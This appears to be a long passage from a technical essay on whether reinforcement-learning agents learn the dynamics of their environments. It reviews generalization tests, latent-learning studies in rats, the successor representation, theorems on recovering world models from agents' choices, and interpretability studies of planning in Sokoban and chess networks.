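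The reverse experiment keeps the appearance the same and changes how things move. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used CartPole, in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The pole's length varied from 0.45 to 0.55 in training and from 0.1 to 1.7 in the tests, where the force of each push also varied far beyond its training range.

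An ordinary agent did well in training but failed with unseen pole lengths. Lu and colleagues then trained a second agent that had to choose its actions from a noisy internal code $Z$ instead of the state $s$. Its objective included a penalty for carrying too much information about the state:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_s\Bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p(Z \mid s)\,\|\,q(Z)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

$R$ is the total reward, and the second term measures how much the code for each state differs from $q$, a fixed bell curve that contains no information about any state. The researchers started without the penalty and gradually increased its weight $\beta$. The resulting agent handled almost all the test settings. It scored above 195 out of 200 with poles up to 6.8 long and pushes many times stronger than in training. When they increased $\beta$ too far, the agent lost this ability.

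Lu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck forced the network to learn a general representation of the dynamics. But a simpler rule, such as "push towards the side the pole is falling", might work for many pole lengths without the agent having to represent the pole's length. The penalty would favour such a rule because it uses little information. The agent could then cope with new physics because its actions no longer depended on details of the old physics.

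A simulated two-dimensional cheetah was a harder test. The researchers varied the density of its torso, and both kinds of agent did worse at densities outside the training range. The bottleneck helped mainly at low densities.

So neither result is strong evidence about whether an agent has learned the original dynamics. An agent with an excellent model of a 0.5-length pole would mispredict how a 1.7-length pole moves, and might fail as a result. A reactive agent might succeed with both poles, just as the policy for the ordinary Key2Door corridor also works on the slippery floor.

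### Rules learned during play

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a system new game-like environments without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the aim by playing. The score depends on both the model and the harness, the software that connects the model to the games, so a fair comparison between two models needs the same harness for both. The benchmark measures how well a system learns rules during play, so a low score wouldn't show that an agent had failed to learn the dynamics of the environments it trained in.

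### When a failure has another cause

A defender of these agents can object that an agent may fail a test even though it has learned the dynamics, either because it misread the image or because the experimenter made a change that no agent could have predicted.

A failed test is weaker evidence against learned dynamics if the altered picture can also confuse an agent that has learned them. Suppose, as a made-up example, that an agent is equally likely to have learned the dynamics or a habit, and that an agent with a habit fails the test 90% of the time. If an agent that has learned the dynamics also fails 60% of the time because the altered picture confuses it, then by Bayes' rule a failure lowers the probability of learned dynamics only from 50% to 40%. If a better test reduces that 60% to 10%, a failure lowers the probability from 50% to 10%.

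Using only familiar pictures would improve the test. The crossed segments in Amidar nearly meet this condition, because the agent sees segments change in this way whenever it plays. Only the combination of crossed segments and a starting position was new. The network's last layer still placed these states far from its training states, so someone who believes the agent learned the dynamics could blame the failure on perception. But if the agent can predict correctly only when the whole picture resembles one from training, its knowledge of the dynamics is significantly limited.

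Delfosse and colleagues tested several agents that receive the positions of objects instead of raw pixels. As expected, changing the colours had very little effect on these agents, but they still lost much of their score in most games with altered play. The exception was a type of agent based on decision trees, which lost less than 30% of its score in 9 of the 15 games. Misreading the picture therefore can't explain all the failures in the simplified games.

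The objection about unforeseeable changes is stronger when the rules themselves change. Suppose the cars in each lane of Freeway move at a constant speed during training. One agent learns a fixed speed for each lane, and another learns to predict each car's next position from its last few positions. Both models predict the cars' movements perfectly in the original game. If the cars are then made to stop, the second model correctly predicts that they will stay still, and the first doesn't. The training data gave no reason to prefer either model, so the first agent's failure doesn't mean that it learned the original dynamics badly.

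People often cope with such changes, but they already know a lot about cars, balls and falling objects before they start to play. In *On Structured Domain Generation for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bono (2022) added random noise to Pacman's transition function and found, in preliminary results, that humans did worse than the trained agents. She suggests that the usual changes may favour people because people find them natural. Her study is a master's thesis on a single game, but it is a good reason not to treat human success as proof that a change was foreseeable.

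The objection is much weaker for the test that gave the agent a new starting place in Amidar. The board, the enemies' timetable and the effects of each move stayed the same, and separate agents trained with random starting places earned 90% of the normal score. The original agent mostly stood still, even though it had enough experience to predict where its first step would lead.

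## Tests with new goals

When an agent fails after a change of rules, it can be hard to tell whether it learned the old rules badly or couldn't have foreseen the new ones. An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing only the goal, that is, what earns a reward. Everything the agent has learned about the dynamics then remains true, although its stored actions and values may be wrong. An agent that has learned the dynamics and can plan with them should find a good new route without practice.

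The general reactive rule in Key2Door passes most of the earlier tests but fails when the goal changes. If the reward moves from the door to location 0, the rule "go left without the key and right with it" takes the agent to the key at location 1, where it turns round one cell short of the reward. A new goal can also distinguish environments that have the same values under the original goal, such as the forks that lead to a red or a blue room. If only the red room earns a reward, going right has a different value at each fork.

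The agent has to find out about the new goal, either by experiencing the new reward or by receiving the goal as an input. Psychologists have used the first method with animals for nearly a century.

### Learning without a reward

Tolman and Honzik (1930), in *Introduction and Removal of Reward, and Maze Performance in Rats*, ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group always found food at the end, another never did, and a third found it only from the eleventh day on. For the first ten days the third group made many more errors than the group that was always fed, but soon after first finding food it made about as few. These rats had evidently learned something about the maze before they found any food in it, an effect psychologists call latent learning.

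Outcome devaluation instead changes the value of a reward that the animal already knows. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for food pellets, then taught them, away from the lever, to associate the pellets with illness. When tested with the lever again, these rats pressed it less than rats that still liked the pellets. The lever delivered nothing during the test, so the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to something unpleasant. They must have combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets.

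Adams (1982) found that rats with much more practice kept pressing despite the devaluation. Psychologists call this a habit, which they define as behaviour that is insensitive to the value of its outcome. Suau and colleagues define habits differently, but the habits they studied also developed through long practice at one task.

### Changed rewards and changed routes

An agent can pass a devaluation test without a model of what each action does. Dayan (1993) described one way in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*. For each state $s$, the agent learns how often it will visit every other state $u$ if it starts from $s$ and follows its policy, with later visits discounted:

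$$M_\pi(s,u) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(s_t=u)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(s_t=u)$ is 1 if the agent is in $u$ at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. These numbers form the successor representation. If each state $u$ gives a reward $r(u)$, the agent can calculate values by multiplying and adding:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_u M_\pi(s,u)\,r(u)$$

When a reward changes, the agent replaces $r(u)$ and has new values at once.

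A change of route is harder. Suppose door A leads to corridor A and then to a red room worth 10, while door B leads to corridor B and then to a blue room worth 1. We ignore discounting. An agent that has learned this building chooses door A. An experimenter can then make door B the better choice in two ways:

- **Reward revaluation.** The experimenter puts the agent straight into each room, where it finds that red is now worth 1 and blue 10.
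- **Transition revaluation.** The rewards stay as they were, but the experimenter starts the agent in each corridor, where it finds that corridor A now leads to the blue room and corridor B to the red one.

The agent then has to choose a door without having gone through either of them again.

| What the agent has stored | Values of doors A and B after the rewards change | Values of doors A and B after the routes change |
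|---|---|---|
| Values only | 10 and 1 (wrong) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | 1 and 10 (right) | 10 and 1 (wrong) |
| Where each single step leads | 1 and 10 (right) | 1 and 10 (right) |

The successor representation fails the second test because its entry for door A still predicts one visit to the red room. The agent learned that prediction as a whole on earlier trips, and new experience in corridor A doesn't change it until the agent goes through the door again or replays old experience. An agent that stores single steps can combine the step through door A with the corridor's new exit.

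Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017) tested how people respond to changes in rewards and to changes in the transitions between states in *The Successor Representation in Human Reinforcement Learning*. People changed their preferences after both, but more after a change in rewards. A perfect planner would adapt equally well to both, and a successor representation alone would fail completely when the transitions changed, so the researchers proposed that people combine planning with a successor representation.

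The successor representation gives wrong values even after some changes of reward, because its predictions assume the old policy. If corridor A has a side exit to a green room and the agent never uses that exit, the predicted number of visits to the room is 0, so a reward of 100 there adds nothing to the estimated value of door A.

Still, a complete and exact successor representation contains more information than the agent uses. With a discount factor between 0 and 1, an investigator could invert the table $M_\pi$ to recover the old probabilities of moving from each state to each other state in one step under the policy, but the agent would continue to fail the route test.

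### Agents that can pursue many goals

Animal experiments usually try one or two new rewards. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that copes with a great many new goals must contain a model of its environment. The proof requires a precise definition of a goal and assumes that the agent receives the goal as an input.

The environment is an MDP without rewards. It has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other. Key2Door violates the last condition because the agent can't put the key back.

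A simple goal is a set of states or actions with a deadline: now, at the next step, or eventually. A sequential goal consists of several simple goals in a fixed order, and its depth is the number of simple goals. An agent achieves an either-or goal by completing any one of several sequences. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that has to repair a machine or else find an engineer and report the fault. The better option depends on how likely the repair is to work and how likely the robot is to find an engineer.

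The agent's failure rate $\delta$ measures how far it falls short of the best possible policy. For every goal $\psi$ up to depth $n$, it must satisfy

$$\Pr(\text{agent achieves } \psi) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_\pi \Pr(\pi \text{ achieves } \psi)$$

If the best policy succeeds half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 succeeds at least 45% of the time. The definition doesn't depend on how the agent works or how it learned.

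### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses the agent's choices to infer probabilities. The slippery corridor, where each move works half the time, can illustrate this. We remove the key and the door so that the agent can always walk between any two of the seven cells. We want to find the probability $p$ that a step right from location 5 reaches location 6.

The agent starts at location 0. It has to attempt this step ten times, walking back to location 5 when necessary, and it can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

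- It moves right first, and then at most $k$ of the ten attempts reach location 6.
- It moves left first, and then more than $k$ of the attempts reach location 6.

The first move only commits the agent to one of the options. Neither that move nor anything the agent does afterwards affects how many attempts succeed, so a good agent picks the option that is more likely to come true.

| $k$ | At most $k$ successes, slippery floor | More than $k$ successes, slippery floor | More than $k$ successes, ordinary floor |
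|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 83% | 100% |
| 4 | 38% | 62% | 100% |
| 5 | 62% | 38% | 100% |
| 6 | 83% | 17% | 100% |

As we raise $k$, a perfect agent on the slippery floor switches from left to right at $k=5$, and dividing by the ten attempts gives an estimate of 0.5. On the ordinary floor every attempt succeeds, so the agent keeps choosing left until $k=10$, which gives an estimate of 1. The best policy for reaching the door was the same in both corridors, but an agent has to behave differently in each to do well on these new goals.

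An investigator needs only the first move for each value of $k$ and does not have to watch the attempts. The procedure also works with an imperfect agent. With a failure rate of 0.5, the agent may choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other. It could choose either option at $k=4$ and $k=5$, so it might switch at 4, 5 or 6, and the estimate would be 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6.

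### The error bound

For a general number of attempts $N$, let $X$ be how many succeed and let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ at which the agent chooses "at most $k$". The argument then takes three steps:

1. The agent's choices just before and at the switch limit how far $k^*$ can lie from the middle of the distribution. The probabilities of $X \le k^*$ and of $X \ge k^*$ must both be at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$.
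2. By a standard inequality (the one-sided Chebyshev inequality), the chance that $X$ is at least $t$ standard deviations above its mean is no more than $1/(1+t^2)$, and the same holds below the mean. Combined with the first step, this means that $k^*$ is within $1/\sqrt{1-\delta}$ standard deviations of the mean.
3. The mean of $X$ is $Np$ and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{Np(1-p)}$. Dividing by $N$ turns the limit on $k^*$ into a limit on the estimate $\hat p = k^*/N$.

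Each attempt adds two simple goals, one for taking the action in the right state and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so the depth is $n = 2N+1$. Theorem 1 follows:

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

An investigator can recover the whole transition function by repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state. The table gives the bound in a few cases. A depth of 51 means 25 attempts, and a depth of 501 means 250.

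| True probability | Failure rate | Largest error at depth 51 | Largest error at depth 501 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.007 |

An agent that succeeds at very deep goals even a tenth as often as the best policy must have the probability roughly right. This guarantee is weaker for rare events. At depth 51, the possible error for an event with a probability of 0.01 is twice that probability, so a competent agent might treat a one-in-a-hundred fall as impossible.

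The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen. An agent with any failure rate below 1 can't choose an option that is certain to fail over one that could succeed, so in a game without chance its choices reveal the transitions exactly.

The theorem assumes success on every goal up to depth $n$, but the proof uses only about $n$ either-or goals for each transition. The assumption is therefore less demanding than it looks, though still strong.

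### Recovering a model from choices

Richens and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. They then used a simplified procedure with weaker guarantees to recover the probabilities, and the table shows the average error.

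| Depth of the goals | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 100 | 0.156 | 0.074 | 0.032 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the worst-case failure rate was 1 and Theorem 1 gave no guarantee. The recovered model still improved with training. Increasing the depth beyond 50 helped very little, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned.

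How good these figures are depends on what the average includes. The probabilities of the 20 next states add up to 1, so if the average covers all of them, estimating zero for every transition would give an error of 0.05. At a depth of 100, only agents with at least 5,000 training steps have a lower error than that. If the average covers only transitions that can occur, estimating zero would give an error of at least 0.2, and all the results in the table are lower.

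The agents in this experiment were explicitly model-based, since each one estimated the transition probabilities from its data and planned with them. The recovery procedure used only their choices. The experiment therefore shows that choices can reveal a model that we know is there, even when the theorem's assumptions fail. The claim that a model-free agent with the same abilities would also contain a model rests on the proof, because the experiment didn't test it.

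### Agents with short horizons or a single goal

The bound in Theorem 1 is useless at depth 1, and a second theorem shows that no other method could give a useful one. The second theorem covers myopic agents, which only have to reach their goal at the next step. Even if such an agent is optimal for every goal of this kind, its policy does not limit the possible values of any single transition probability.

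An agent at location 5 whose goal is to reach location 6 next should step right whether the step works 50% or 100% of the time. Its choice shows only that stepping right is at least as likely to work as stepping left. The proof uses an environment in which all actions have identical effects. Every choice is then optimal, whatever the probability of each next state, so any policy is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for a given transition.

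Most of the agents in the earlier experiments fall outside Theorem 1 for a different reason. A PPO agent trained for one score may plan far ahead, but it has no input for a goal, so an investigator can't ask it to choose between the two options. We could feed it the goals anyway and let it ignore them. Suppose it always moves right first on the slippery floor. With $k=0$, this counts as choosing the option in which all ten attempts fail. That happens about once in a thousand times, while the other option almost always comes true. The agent's failure rate is therefore at least 0.999, and the bound on the error at depth 21 is about 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't be wrong by more than 1.

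A stronger theorem couldn't fix this, because the best policy for reaching the door is the same on both floors. Some recent agents accept sequential goals of the right form, and Richens and colleagues suggest applying their procedure to those agents.

### Random choices and hidden states

Theorem 1 also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions, but the result covers agents that act at random only if their failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that chooses between the two options by coin toss succeeds half the time, which is at least half as often as the best policy. It can therefore reach a failure rate of 0.5 on these goals without knowing anything about the probability.

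The guarantee is also weaker for agents that act at random than for those that don't. For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error rises from 0.11 to about 0.19 at depth 51 and from 0.03 to about 0.05 at depth 501.

The result for hidden states holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can move at random until it happens to make each attempt, which works as well as any other method because there is no time limit. The only decision that matters is the first move, and the agent needs the true probability to choose it correctly. But it could hardly have learned this probability from observations that never change, so ordinary training is unlikely to produce the agent that the theorem describes in such a world.

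Cifuentes points out that penalising delay might make the result false. An optimal agent also may not need to know the dynamics at all if goals refer to what it observes instead of the true state. For example, when every state looks the same, no goal about observations depends on how the states change.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't act at random. Each goal offers only two sequences, such as "all of the next $r$ attempts succeed" and "all of the next $j$ attempts fail". Their probabilities are $p^r$ and $(1-p)^j$, and an investigator can narrow down $p$ by varying $r$ and $j$. The error shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\log n)/n$, which is faster than the general bound in Theorem 1.

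### Knowing parts of the dynamics

An agent may know the transitions on its usual routes well and others hardly at all. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is normal. They prove that if an agent without memory is less than optimal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is a deep enough goal on which it fails more often than that. Small weaknesses compound, so an agent that is 1% less likely than the best policy to complete a step it must repeat 500 times succeeds less than 1% as often.

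They therefore test one transition at a time, using goals whose best success rate depends on that transition alone. The agent chooses between exactly $r$ successes and exactly $r+1$ successes in a series of attempts, for each value of $r$. If its failure rate on these goals is below 0.5, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}$$

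The first part of the new bound shrinks faster with $n$ than the bound in Theorem 1, but the second part doesn't shrink. With a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the second part alone is 0.03, about the same as the bound in Theorem 1 at depth 501. The new bound is therefore most useful when the failure rate is very low or the goals aren't very deep.

Lu and colleagues certify a transition by checking whether its true probability lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. The investigator must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. This makes the test unsuitable for discovering an unknown environment, but someone testing an agent in a game usually knows the rules.

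They tested the method in a maze with 625 cells. Their agents reliably fetched a key and opened a door when the task relied on transitions that had passed the test. When the task instead involved a pen and paper at transitions that had failed, the agents behaved erratically and often went in loops. These agents also planned with explicit models, so the results show that the test can find the weak parts of a known model.

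A failed test is harder to interpret. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent performs badly enough on a set of goals, someone can construct a false transition function under which the same behaviour would count as competent. Without an external check, an investigator who assumes competence may recover dynamics that explain the agent's choices but don't match the environment.

### Remembering which rules apply

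Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals. Suppose two lamps always change at the same moment. To reach any goal involving the lamps, an agent needs to know how likely each combination of lamp states is after each action. It needs to know which lamp controls the other only if someone interferes, for example by holding the first lamp off. Richens and Everitt showed in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent able to adapt to enough such interventions must have learned a causal model.

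In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Yamin, Deka and colleagues consider an agent that faces several sets of rules and must work out from experience which one applies. They prove that if two sets of rules require different actions in the same state for the same goal, an agent that does nearly as well as possible under both must reach that state with different memories in the two cases. Otherwise it would choose in the same way and do badly under at least one of them.

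Their test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal tells the agent whether to reach the end of the upper or the lower arm, but under one set of rules the effects of the "up" and "down" actions are swapped. The agent can find out whether they are swapped only by trying one of the actions. An agent that guesses succeeds 50% of the time.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
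| DQN without memory | 19% |
| DQN with a window of recent states and actions | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees states | 75% |
| Recurrent network, sees states and actions | 78% |
| DQN without memory, told which rules apply | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told which rules apply | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. The recurrent networks, which carry an internal memory from step to step, did no better when given the rules, so their remaining failures probably came from difficulties in training rather than from failing to identify the rules.

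An agent can succeed here by combining a reactive rule with just one bit of memory, which records whether the actions are swapped. A second theorem goes further and shows that if the memory contains enough information to predict the values of a rich set of one-step test goals, the local dynamics can be decoded from it. But the value of a one-step goal such as "be in the upper arm next" is the probability of getting there, so this theorem assumes something very close to what it proves.

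### The good regulator theorem

People sometimes cite a much older paper, Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970), for the claim that successful agents must contain models. A regulator keeps a system under control, as a thermostat does.

Richens and colleagues explain that the theorem proves much less than the title suggests. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy, one that always takes the same action in the same state. The "model" is this mapping from states to actions.

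The constant policy "always go right" counts as a model in this sense because it assigns one action to every state, but nobody could use it to predict where a move leads or even to tell two states apart. This policy also had a perfect consistency score in Key2Door. The good regulator theorem therefore doesn't support inferring learned dynamics from consistent actions. Theorem 1 yields the transition probabilities themselves, but it makes the much stronger assumption that the agent succeeds on many deep goals.

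### A model the agent need not use

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy determines a model of the environment. This doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

An agent could choose every move by looking it up in an enormous table that lists the best first move for every history and every goal up to depth 501. This agent would fully satisfy the theorem's conditions. An investigator could recover the dynamics from the table, as with the table of action values for Key2Door, even though the agent never predicts a next state.

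A table of that size is impractical, and a network that handles a huge range of goals after limited training must use a more efficient method. It might simulate outcomes step by step or use shortcuts that happen to give the right choices. The theorem applies to both.

The procedure can also miss an agent's knowledge. If an agent has learned the dynamics but plans badly, its choices may be too poor for the theorem to guarantee an accurate estimate. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume the agent acts nearly optimally according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, including its mistakes. But this assumes that the agent has a model, which is what we wanted to test.

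## Evidence from inside the network

Recovering a model from the policy alone requires an agent that accepts goals as inputs and achieves many of them, which most trained agents can't do. An investigator who has the network can also examine its activations, the numbers its units compute for each input.

### What a probe can find

A probe is a small model that an investigator trains to predict some fact from a network's activations. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe multiplies the activations $g$ by one set of weights $w_k$ for each possible answer $k$ and picks the answer with the highest score:

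$$\ell_k = w_k^{\top} g$$

If the probe predicts well on new data, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to read.

However, the probe may have learned the fact by itself. Suppose an agent trained in the ordinary Key2Door corridor is run on the slippery floor, and we train a probe to predict how likely a step is to succeed. The probe will correctly predict 50%, although the network has never trained on a slippery floor. Richens and colleagues point out that such methods can leave it unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or both.

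Investigators therefore compare the probe with a control. They can train the same kind of probe on the raw observation, which shows how much a probe can predict without the network. They can also train one on a copy of the network with random weights, which still mixes information from different parts of the input but has learned nothing. On the slippery floor, both controls would also give 50%, which would expose the mistake.

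### States, futures and transitions

A network can represent the present state without representing how it will change. An agent that goes left without the key and right with it has to represent whether it has the key, but a probe that reads this perfectly doesn't show whether the network represents where a move leads. Richens and colleagues therefore reserve the term "world model" for something that predicts transitions.

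A probe that predicts the future may not have found the dynamics. A Key2Door agent with a fixed habit always walks from location 3 to location 6 in three steps, so a probe can predict where it will be three steps later by adding three to its present location. The transition function also covers actions the agent won't take. To show that a network has learned it, we need evidence about the effects of actions that doesn't depend on the agent's usual choices.

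### Plans in a Sokoban agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined an agent that had learned the game over 250 million transitions without an explicit model. Its network has three layers with memory, each laid out like the board with 32 activations per square. The layers run three times before each move.

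The researchers trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. The possible answers were the four directions and "never".

The probes' scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a probe's answers that are right with the share of cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. The table gives the second layer's F1, averaged over the five answers, so a probe can't score well by always answering "never".

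| What the probe predicts | Activations, one square | Raw observation, one square | Activations, 3 × 3 squares | Raw observation, 3 × 3 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's next approach | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| The next push of a box | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square comparison is a little unfair to the control, because the raw observation of a square doesn't include the walls and boxes around it, while the network's activations for that square already combine information from elsewhere on the board. With 3 × 3 squares, the control does about twice as well as it does with one, but a large gap remains.

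These probes predict what the agent will do, so by themselves they show a planned sequence of actions, not necessarily knowledge of the dynamics. But the plan develops in a way that a stored route wouldn't. When Bush and colleagues made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the plan that the probes read from the network became more accurate during the wait. They also examined the agent at 50 points early in training, and found that the probes began to work well at about the same stage as the agent began to solve extra levels when made to wait.

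### Changing the activations

A network may contain information that it doesn't use. An investigator can test whether the network uses the information through a causal intervention, which involves changing the activations while the network is running and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, either for the agent or for a box. They made 200 levels of each type by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. The agent normally took the short route. They then added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random vectors of similar size.

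| Layer | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely between sets, perhaps because almost any large disturbance on the short route can drive the agent off it. The difference between the columns is the fairest summary, and it is large except for the box's route in the first layer.

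These levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a similar agent and intervened on it in hard levels, measuring how often changing a probe's prediction changed the agent's action to match. The best-case figure counts an intervention as successful if any of the alternative directions worked without leaving a box obviously stuck.

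| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next move | 0.86 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move | 0.72 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| The next box | 0.74 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| The next target | 0.54 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box fairly well, but editing the representation it read hardly affected the agent. An investigator who looked only at the F1 scores would have concluded that the network used this information.

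A weak effect can also come from a flawed probe. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later study of the same network, found that the earlier probes had given some weight to activations that merely correlated with the plan. Editing the relevant activations directly raised the best-case effect for the agent's direction from 20.7% to 53.2%. The remaining shortfall is partly because these activations matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

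### Transitions in the weights

In their 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues also found more direct evidence of learned dynamics by examining the network's weights. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. They found that many channels stand for a direction. If a channel for "right" is active at a square, the agent plans to push a box right from there.

The weights between these channels form small grids called kernels, which the network applies in the same way all over the board. The researchers describe how the kernels build a plan:

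1. The network activates a few squares next to the boxes and the targets.
2. If "right" is active at one square, a kernel activates it at the next square to the right, which is where a rightward push would put the box. Other kernels work backwards from the targets or turn corners.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along the path and erase its last few steps, so that a different path can form.
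4. If two paths compete for the same box, the channel with the stronger activation suppresses the other.

The second step contains part of a transition function, since the kernel encodes how far and in which direction a push moves a box. The kernel applies to every square, whether or not the agent goes there, so a correlation along the agent's usual paths can't explain it. By making these kernels 1.4 times as strong, the researchers also got the agent to solve a 40 × 40 level, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards (counting the outer walls).

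They tested the channels by erasing what each had stored from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Because the first group was larger, they also tried a random 37 of the path channels, and the reduction was still 41.3%. They found similar kernels in four more networks trained from different random starts.

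Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only some components of a transition model, which seems right. The network doesn't output a complete next board, and its designers built in some of its generality by using an architecture that treats every square alike. But a general reactive rule doesn't need weights that encode where a push leads, so finding such weights is much better evidence of learned dynamics than good play in new levels.

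It is less clear whether the agent compares plans by their expected value, which many people would require before calling it search. In 2024, the researchers couldn't find a representation of each plan's value and concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search in this sense. The later work found competition between paths, but the agent mostly prefers short paths because they connect a box to its target first. Activation strength doesn't reflect the penalty for each extra step.

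### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the program that failed some consistency checks on its ratings, normally combines a network with a search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the network without the search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). The network has 15 layers and 109 million weights, chooses a move in one pass, and keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

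"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 chess puzzles that each have a single winning move, and keeps the about 22,500 that Leela's network solved and a weaker version didn't. For each puzzle, it looks inside the network for information about the third move, the one Leela would play after the opponent's reply.

The researchers used activation patching, which inserts activations from one position into the network's computation for another. They altered each puzzle slightly, for example by removing a piece, in a way that changed Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network. They then inserted activations from the altered puzzle one square at a time. In the tenth layer, doing this for the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%.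 Doing it for the most influential unrelated square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

A probe also predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised copy of the network.

These results concern one line of play, which a network might have learned as a pattern. The evidence about dynamics comes from attention heads, the parts of the network that pass information between squares. Of the 360 heads, 78 mostly link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information about the square where that piece lands. In 60% of the tested puzzles, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela's choice of first move therefore seems to depend on what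 a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

However, Leela didn't have to learn all of this from experience. For each square, its input lists the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move, so the designers supplied part of the dynamics. This version also learned by imitating an earlier program's searches, which used the real rules. Leela is good evidence that a network can look ahead internally, but weaker evidence that an agent would learn to do so from rewards alone.

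The puzzles were also chosen to require calculation. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

### Right inside, wrong move

An agent can also represent the right answer and fail to act on it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each of Leela's layers through the network's final output stage to see which move it would play if it stopped at that layer. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the complete network played a different one.

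Intermediate layers play much worse than the full network, so one might find the right move by luck. Sandmann and colleagues therefore repeated Jenner's tests on these puzzles and found the same signs of look-ahead, with somewhat smaller effects. In 97% of the puzzles, the network also rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose.

The winning move usually began a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced it with a quiet move. The researchers found that the later layers increasingly favour safe play. When they adjusted the activations to counteract this preference, the network found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles. Some of these recoveries may have come from a general preference for aggressive moves, since 87.3% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice.

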